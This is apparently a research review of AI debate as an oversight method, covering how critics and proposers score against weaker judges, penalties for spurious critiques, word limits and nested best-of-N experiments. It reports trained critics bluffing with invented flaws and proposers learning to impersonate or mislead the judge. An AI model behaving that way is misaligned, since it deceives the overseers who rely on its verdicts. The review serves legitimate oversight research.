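Wells and colleagues suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This targets the basic fault in the reward, which gives a critic no reason to be honest about a correct solution. Neither team has tested it. The proposer would have an incentive to call every critique spurious, so the judge would have to decide which ones are, and bluffing earned critics reward because the judge makes errors.

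For example, suppose a bluff gains the critic 0.5 when it works and the judge catches 20% of bluffs. Bluffing stops paying when the penalty $F$ is large enough that

$$0.2F\geq0.8\times0.5,$$

or at least 2. If the judge wrongly calls only 5% of sound objections spurious, they still earn an average of $0.95\times0.5-0.05\times2=0.375$. If it wrongly penalises 20% of them, they earn nothing on average, and the penalty discourages real criticism as much as bluffing. Subtle objections would probably suffer most because a weak judge is most likely to mistake them for bluffs.

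Rewarding the critic for a correct verdict would eliminate the incentive to bluff, but it requires an answer key. The slow progress in Kenton and colleagues' experiment suggests that an incentive to be honest isn't enough if the judge is hard to persuade. They also tried allowing draws, which might have given a critic an alternative to inventing a flaw, but in preliminary runs this worked no better than having no critic.

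Wells and colleagues also suggest having both sides write their last statements at the same time, so that the critic couldn't see the rebuttal before choosing its final attack. This wouldn't stop a back-stab, because the critic could still pretend to agree at first and save its accusation for its last statement, which the proposer wouldn't see in time to respond. Requiring the critic to raise every objection in its first critique would deal with that more directly, but it would also exclude errors the critic notices later.

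No training experiment has tested either rule. The closest evidence is from Kenton and colleagues, who found that a weakened judge did better when the proposer could reply to the critique and so had the last word, although the critics kept bluffing. Adding the reply changed both who spoke last and how much the judge heard, so it isn't clear which change helped.

Word limits have the best evidence behind them. They target the judge's preference for longer text, which let critics win nearly every debate in the early DeepMind runs. Accuracy also collapsed in those runs, which suggests that something else went wrong, because a judge that rejected everything would give the proposer no reason to prefer wrong answers. Perhaps the few votes that critics didn't win favoured wrong solutions, or training the critic damaged the parameters it shared with the proposer. Kenton and colleagues don't report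 which. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words followed similar courses and reached similar peaks.

The limits curb the critic's wins but don't make it honest. As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the limits also leave less room for the critiques that might matter most. The objection that no three positive numbers could produce the proposer's claimed minimum fitted within 100 words. Explaining an error that only appears when someone compares two distant parts of a long proof may take more than 150, and the critic gets no reward for finding an error it can't explain to the judge.

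## Whether further rounds and stronger critics add substance

A word limit does little harm if judges learn most of what they need from one short critique. Experimenters can test whether they do, without training any model, by giving a judge the same debate with and without its later speeches.

A later speech could help the judge by adding something new, such as a counterexample. It might instead be a better version of a speech the judge would have heard anyway, because the debater wrote several drafts and kept the best. Or it might just give the judge more text to think with, in which case a long speech from the proposer alone would help as much as an opponent's reply.

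### What the judge learns from each speech

Elasky and colleagues varied how much of a debate the judge read. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic states whether it agrees and gives its reasons. Two more rounds of speeches follow, in which both sides write at the same time, so each sees the other's speech only in the next round. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and later added over 700 olympiad-style maths problems.

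The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in four conditions. In "defended answer", the proposer argues for its solution without a critic. Each pair lists the debater first and the judge second. For the open models, the number before "B" is the parameter count in billions.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Defended answer | Answer and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
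| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
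| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The first critique raises the score by 14 to 19 points in three rows and by about 7 in a fourth. The later speeches raise it in four rows and lower it in four, by less than 2 points in every row except the last, where they lower the weakest judge's score by 5. On the three puzzle and code pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches 94% to 99% of the time.

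More text doesn't explain the gain either. In maths, letting the proposer defend its answer lowered the score by 7 to 11 points, because the proposer persuaded judges to accept wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues also tried giving the judge two independent consultants on the programming problems, each defending its own solution. This made no clear difference for the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the smaller pairing's score by almost 6 points.

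One-sided defence does harm, so comparing debate with it also makes debate look better in maths than it is. For gpt-oss, full debate beats the defended answer by 6 points but does no better than showing the judge the answer alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, debate's advantage is 15.5 points over the defended answer but about 5 over the answer alone. The answer-only comparison is more useful to a developer deciding whether to add a critic, because it more closely matches the single-player baseline in training.

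Where debate helped on code, nearly all the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong programs. With the larger Qwen pairing, the judge accepted 86.4% of solutions after a one-sided defence and 79.0% after a debate. Elasky and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that it accepted correct programs about equally often in both cases. Since only about 26% of the programs were wrong, its acceptance rate for wrong programs must have fallen by about 28 points. The paper reports that false positives fell by 7 to 10 points across the three pairings, apparently as a share of all verdicts.

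### Critiques that judges check

One of the programming problems asks for a tree with $n$ vertices whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The smallest possible sum is $2n-1$, which occurs when every vertex except the root is a child of the root, since the root's subtree then has $n$ vertices and the other $n-1$ subtrees have one each. The proposer's program, however, rejected a request only if $s$ was less than $n$. Elasky and colleagues describe how the judge, without a critic, retraced the sample cases, drew up a table of checks and accepted the program. When a critic supplied the lower bound and a failing case, the judge derived the bound again, traced $n=3$ and $s=3$, saw that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

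In another debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when $n=0$. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, rejected the objection with high confidence after making a table of checks in which the program handled $n=0$ as a special case. The program contained no such case and would have printed 4. The objection was specific and easy to check, but it had no effect because the judge only appeared to check it.

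Elasky and colleagues conclude from their code and puzzle experiments that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The debaters in every pairing were better at checking solutions than at writing them, including in the two pairings where debate didn't help, so that ability alone isn't enough.

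In full debates, judges in the three successful pairings did their own checking in at least 91% of correct verdicts. For gpt-oss, this rate fell from 82% after a one-sided defence to 16% after a single critique, and for the smaller Qwen pairing it fell from 67% to 25%. The later speeches raised these rates to 31% and 53%. So rebuttals seemed to make weak judges check more, but their verdicts didn't become reliably better.

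Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiments can't show whether either would be enough by itself. The experiments also included only five pairings, and the successful ones used more capable models.

A rerun with a stronger judge supports the idea that the critic has to supply information the judge lacks. The rerun used the same Qwen debates on programming problems but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written the speeches. The score after a one-sided defence rose from 0.692 to 0.805, while the score after a debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 3 because the new judge could find more of the errors without a critic.

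In the successful pairings, the judge scored within 3 points of what the critic scored when classifying answers itself. A judge would produce this result by following the critic's opinion or by checking every claim. The larger Qwen judge did much worse when its critic was wrong, which suggests that deference explains much of the result. A commenter on the post by Elasky and colleagues objected that letting the critic agree makes the method more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. The critics that Kenton and colleagues trained to win stopped conceding, so a judge that benefits from following a candid critic could do badly once training gives the critic a reason to attack everything.

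### Testing stronger critics with a game tree

Arcadia Alignment tested a more adversarial game, in which the critic must always attack and the proposer must always defend. To vary the strength of each side separately, the team used nested best-of-N:

1. The model writes $N$ solutions to a problem.
2. It writes $M$ critiques of each solution.
3. The judge reads each solution with each critique and says yes or no. The researchers take the probability the judge gives to "yes" as the proposer's score.
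4. For each solution, they calculate the average score it would get if the critic drew $m$ critiques at random and used the most damaging one.
5. They calculate how often the proposer would submit each solution if it drew $n$ of them and submitted the one with the highest score from step 4.
6. They use the answer key to find how often the submitted solution is correct.

When $m=1$, the critic uses a random critique. Raising $m$ makes the critic stronger without generating any new text, because the calculation only changes how often it uses each critique. If a solution ranks $r$th from the bottom in a pool of $N$, the chance that best-of-$n$ selects it is

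$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With two solutions and $n=2$, the higher-scoring one wins three times out of four. It loses only when both draws are the other solution.

In an invented example, solution A is correct, solution B is wrong, and each has two critiques. One critique of B is vague, and the other names its error.

| Solution | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 | Average with $m=1$ | Average with $m=2$ |
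|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| B (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With $m=2$, the critic uses the more damaging critique three quarters of the time, so B's average score is $0.75\times0.5+0.25\times0.9=0.60$. B outscores A against the ordinary critic, so a best-of-2 proposer submits the correct solution only 25% of the time. That rises to 75% against the stronger critic, because A then outscores B.

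But suppose B is the correct solution and the damaging critique is a bluff that the judge believes. The scores are the same, but strengthening the critic now lowers accuracy from 75% to 25%. A stronger critic in this game is one that moves the judge further, so its effect on accuracy depends on whether real errors move the judge more than invented ones.

### What the game tree showed

The main experiments used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and Qwen3.6-35B for the judge. For each problem, the team generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals to every critique. Each problem required more than 52,000 speeches and cost about $500, so the main results cover only 28 problems. The team chose problems that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right.

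On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval without a critique lowered their accuracy even as the judge's approval rose. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the drop, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, selecting for the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critique, and the critique and rebuttal each raised it further.

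The third set was theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. Here the critique helped, but the rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the proposer win more often. When a rebuttal traces a program on the critic's input, the judge can follow the steps. In Lean, the rebuttal may instead assert that a certain lemma exists in the library and proves the goal, and a judge that can't run Lean has trouble checking that. This may explain the difference, but Arcadia Alignment didn't test it.

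The team also checked whether debate helped only because it used more text, by giving a proposer with no critic a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programs and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean proofs. In a further test on programs, letting the judge reason before its verdict raised accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little. This suggests that a stronger model's speeches gave the judge information it couldn't work out by writing more itself.

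These findings don't necessarily contradict Elasky and colleagues' finding that later speeches add almost nothing, because the two teams' critics had different jobs. Arcadia Alignment's critics had to attack correct solutions too, which gave the proposer many false accusations to rebut. When Elasky and colleagues' critics were wrong, they had usually endorsed a wrong answer. The proposer had no reason to correct that mistake, so more rounds were unlikely to help. The two studies also used different measures. A rebuttal that raises a correct solution's score from 0.6 to 0.8 leaves a yes-or-no verdict unchanged, but it can change which of 50 solutions the proposer submits.

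Making the critic stronger had almost no effect on average. On all three tasks, the best of ten critiques led to about the same proposer accuracy as an ordinary one, and the same was true of rebuttals. However, a stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, usually by producing a numerical counterexample, although the winning critic's arithmetic was wrong in the random-walk problem. It made the results worse on the problem about the cheapest mix of machines, where no critic found a working counterexample.

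Arcadia Alignment treats this null result as inconclusive. A slightly stronger critic can't change the ranking of solutions much. A much stronger one could, but its score depends on the few most damaging critiques in the pool, so the estimates become noisy. The proposer was also still improving against the ordinary critic at the highest level of selection tested, which left little for a better critic to fix.

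### Many critiques or one strong critique

A follow-up comment under the post offers another explanation. When a solution has several critiques, a researcher can average the judge's scores over all of them or use only the most damaging critique. According to the comment, averaging had a large effect, and choosing the most damaging critique added very little beyond that, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

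Averaging helps because a single critique is a noisy test. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.65 on average and a wrong one 0.55, but individual critiques move either score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the variation follows a bell curve, one critique of each solution puts them in the right order about 59% of the time. Averaging 50 critiques of each raises this to about 95%. None of the 50 has to be better than the original one, and many can be wrong, as long as critiques lower the scores of wrong solutions more on average.

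The commenter also says that this kind of averaging beat majority voting by about 20 points. Majority voting means asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. The commenter found the gap surprising because majority voting had matched more elaborate ways of combining answers in recent work.

The claim that "an ordinary critic is enough" needs qualifying, because in nested best-of-N even the unoptimised critic's score is an average over 50 critiques of each solution. The accuracy gain may therefore come from combining many mediocre objections, which is useful to a developer but is little evidence about whether competition makes any one of them more substantive.

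### Why fixed critics worked in one study and failed in another

Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic brought most of the benefit, but Kenton and colleagues saw no gain in preliminary runs that trained proposers against fixed critics. These results are hard to reconcile, and the evidence for both is limited. Kenton and colleagues report theirs in one sentence without figures, and Arcadia Alignment's result comes from a few dozen problems.

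The most obvious difference is the amount of optimisation. Best-of-10 can make a speech at most ten times as likely, so a trick that appears in one solution in 10,000 would still appear in no more than one in 1,000. Training has no such limit, and the trained proposers learned to impersonate the judge in almost every solution. A fixed critic can answer the mistakes a proposer makes at the start but can't adapt when the proposer learns new ones. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary one. Its method also works on each problem separately, so it can't detect a trick that spreads from one problem to all the others.

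The DeepMind training procedure is also noisier because each alternative solution gets only one critique. Having the judge vote repeatedly averages out variation between its votes, but not chance variation in the quality of the critique. Some of that variation should cancel out over many training steps, so noise alone would be more likely to slow learning than to stop it.

The task may matter as much as the number of rounds or the strength of the critic. A critic can prove a program wrong with a single failing input, but exposing a bad step in a maths solution may give the judge no reason to reject the answer, which can still be right. When Elasky and colleagues tried debates on olympiad problems, models often reached the right answer through nonsensical reasoning. The team suspected the models had memorised the answers, but the same thing happened on problems from olympiads held in the previous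 few months.

Their results with untrained critics fit this explanation. On maths, adding a critique to the answer raised the score by 7 points in one of three pairings and left it unchanged or slightly lower in the other two. Kenton and colleagues also scored only the final answer, so a fixed critic might have added little to their baseline even if the proposer had learned no new tactics.

The difference between the judges seems less important. Arcadia Alignment's usual judge answered in one word, while the DeepMind judge reasoned at length and could solve two thirds of the problems itself, so it needed a critic less. But when Arcadia Alignment let its judge reason about programs, the critic was still useful.

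Given these differences, both findings could be correct. A fixed critic may be enough to choose among solutions a model already writes, especially on programming problems, but still fail to stop a proposer from learning to mislead over a long training run. Testing this would require training proposers against fixed and learning critics on the same programming problems, with the same judge and the same number of critiques per solution.

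### When another turn is worth having

The first critique usually adds the most because it is the first speech by someone with no stake in the original solution. A later turn is likely to add substance when the previous speech made a specific claim that is wrong or incomplete, and the next speaker can show this in a way the judge can follow. For example, if a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the proposer can trace the program on that input line by line. A critic who says only that the solution lacks rigour gives the proposer nothing specific to answer, so the proposer will probably repeat its case.

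A true reply can mislead the judge if the debate ends there. In the random-walk problem, the proposer could point out that the critic's value of 4 was wrong, and a judge might take this as a defence of the program. The critic would need one more turn to say that the true value is 5 and the program still returns 6.

Further turns add little when the debaters share a blind spot, which is more likely when both are copies of one model. They also can't correct a mistake the judge makes after the last speech, like the special case that gpt-oss-20B imagined. Elasky and colleagues found a similar problem in the larger Qwen pairing. In some debates both sides agreed that a program was correct, and the judge accepted this after the opening speeches but rejected it after the full debate. The judge had often invented its own counterexample, sometimes with arithmetic errors. It had been prompted to distrust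 the proposer's defence and check the program independently. With a simpler prompt, the score after the full debate rose slightly, from 0.833 to 0.847, which matched the score after the first critique alone.

Once debaters run out of checkable points but are still rewarded for winning, they can improve only their presentation. But the shouting rebuttals from the debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained still helped the weakened judge, so a turn that reads badly may still have some value in training. Training might also teach debaters to get more out of later rounds, which is why Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates without training.

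Rebuttal works unusually well for programs and puzzles because a single input or grid cell can settle a dispute. Research seldom offers such decisive evidence, and a research note from November 2026 found that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at checking research.
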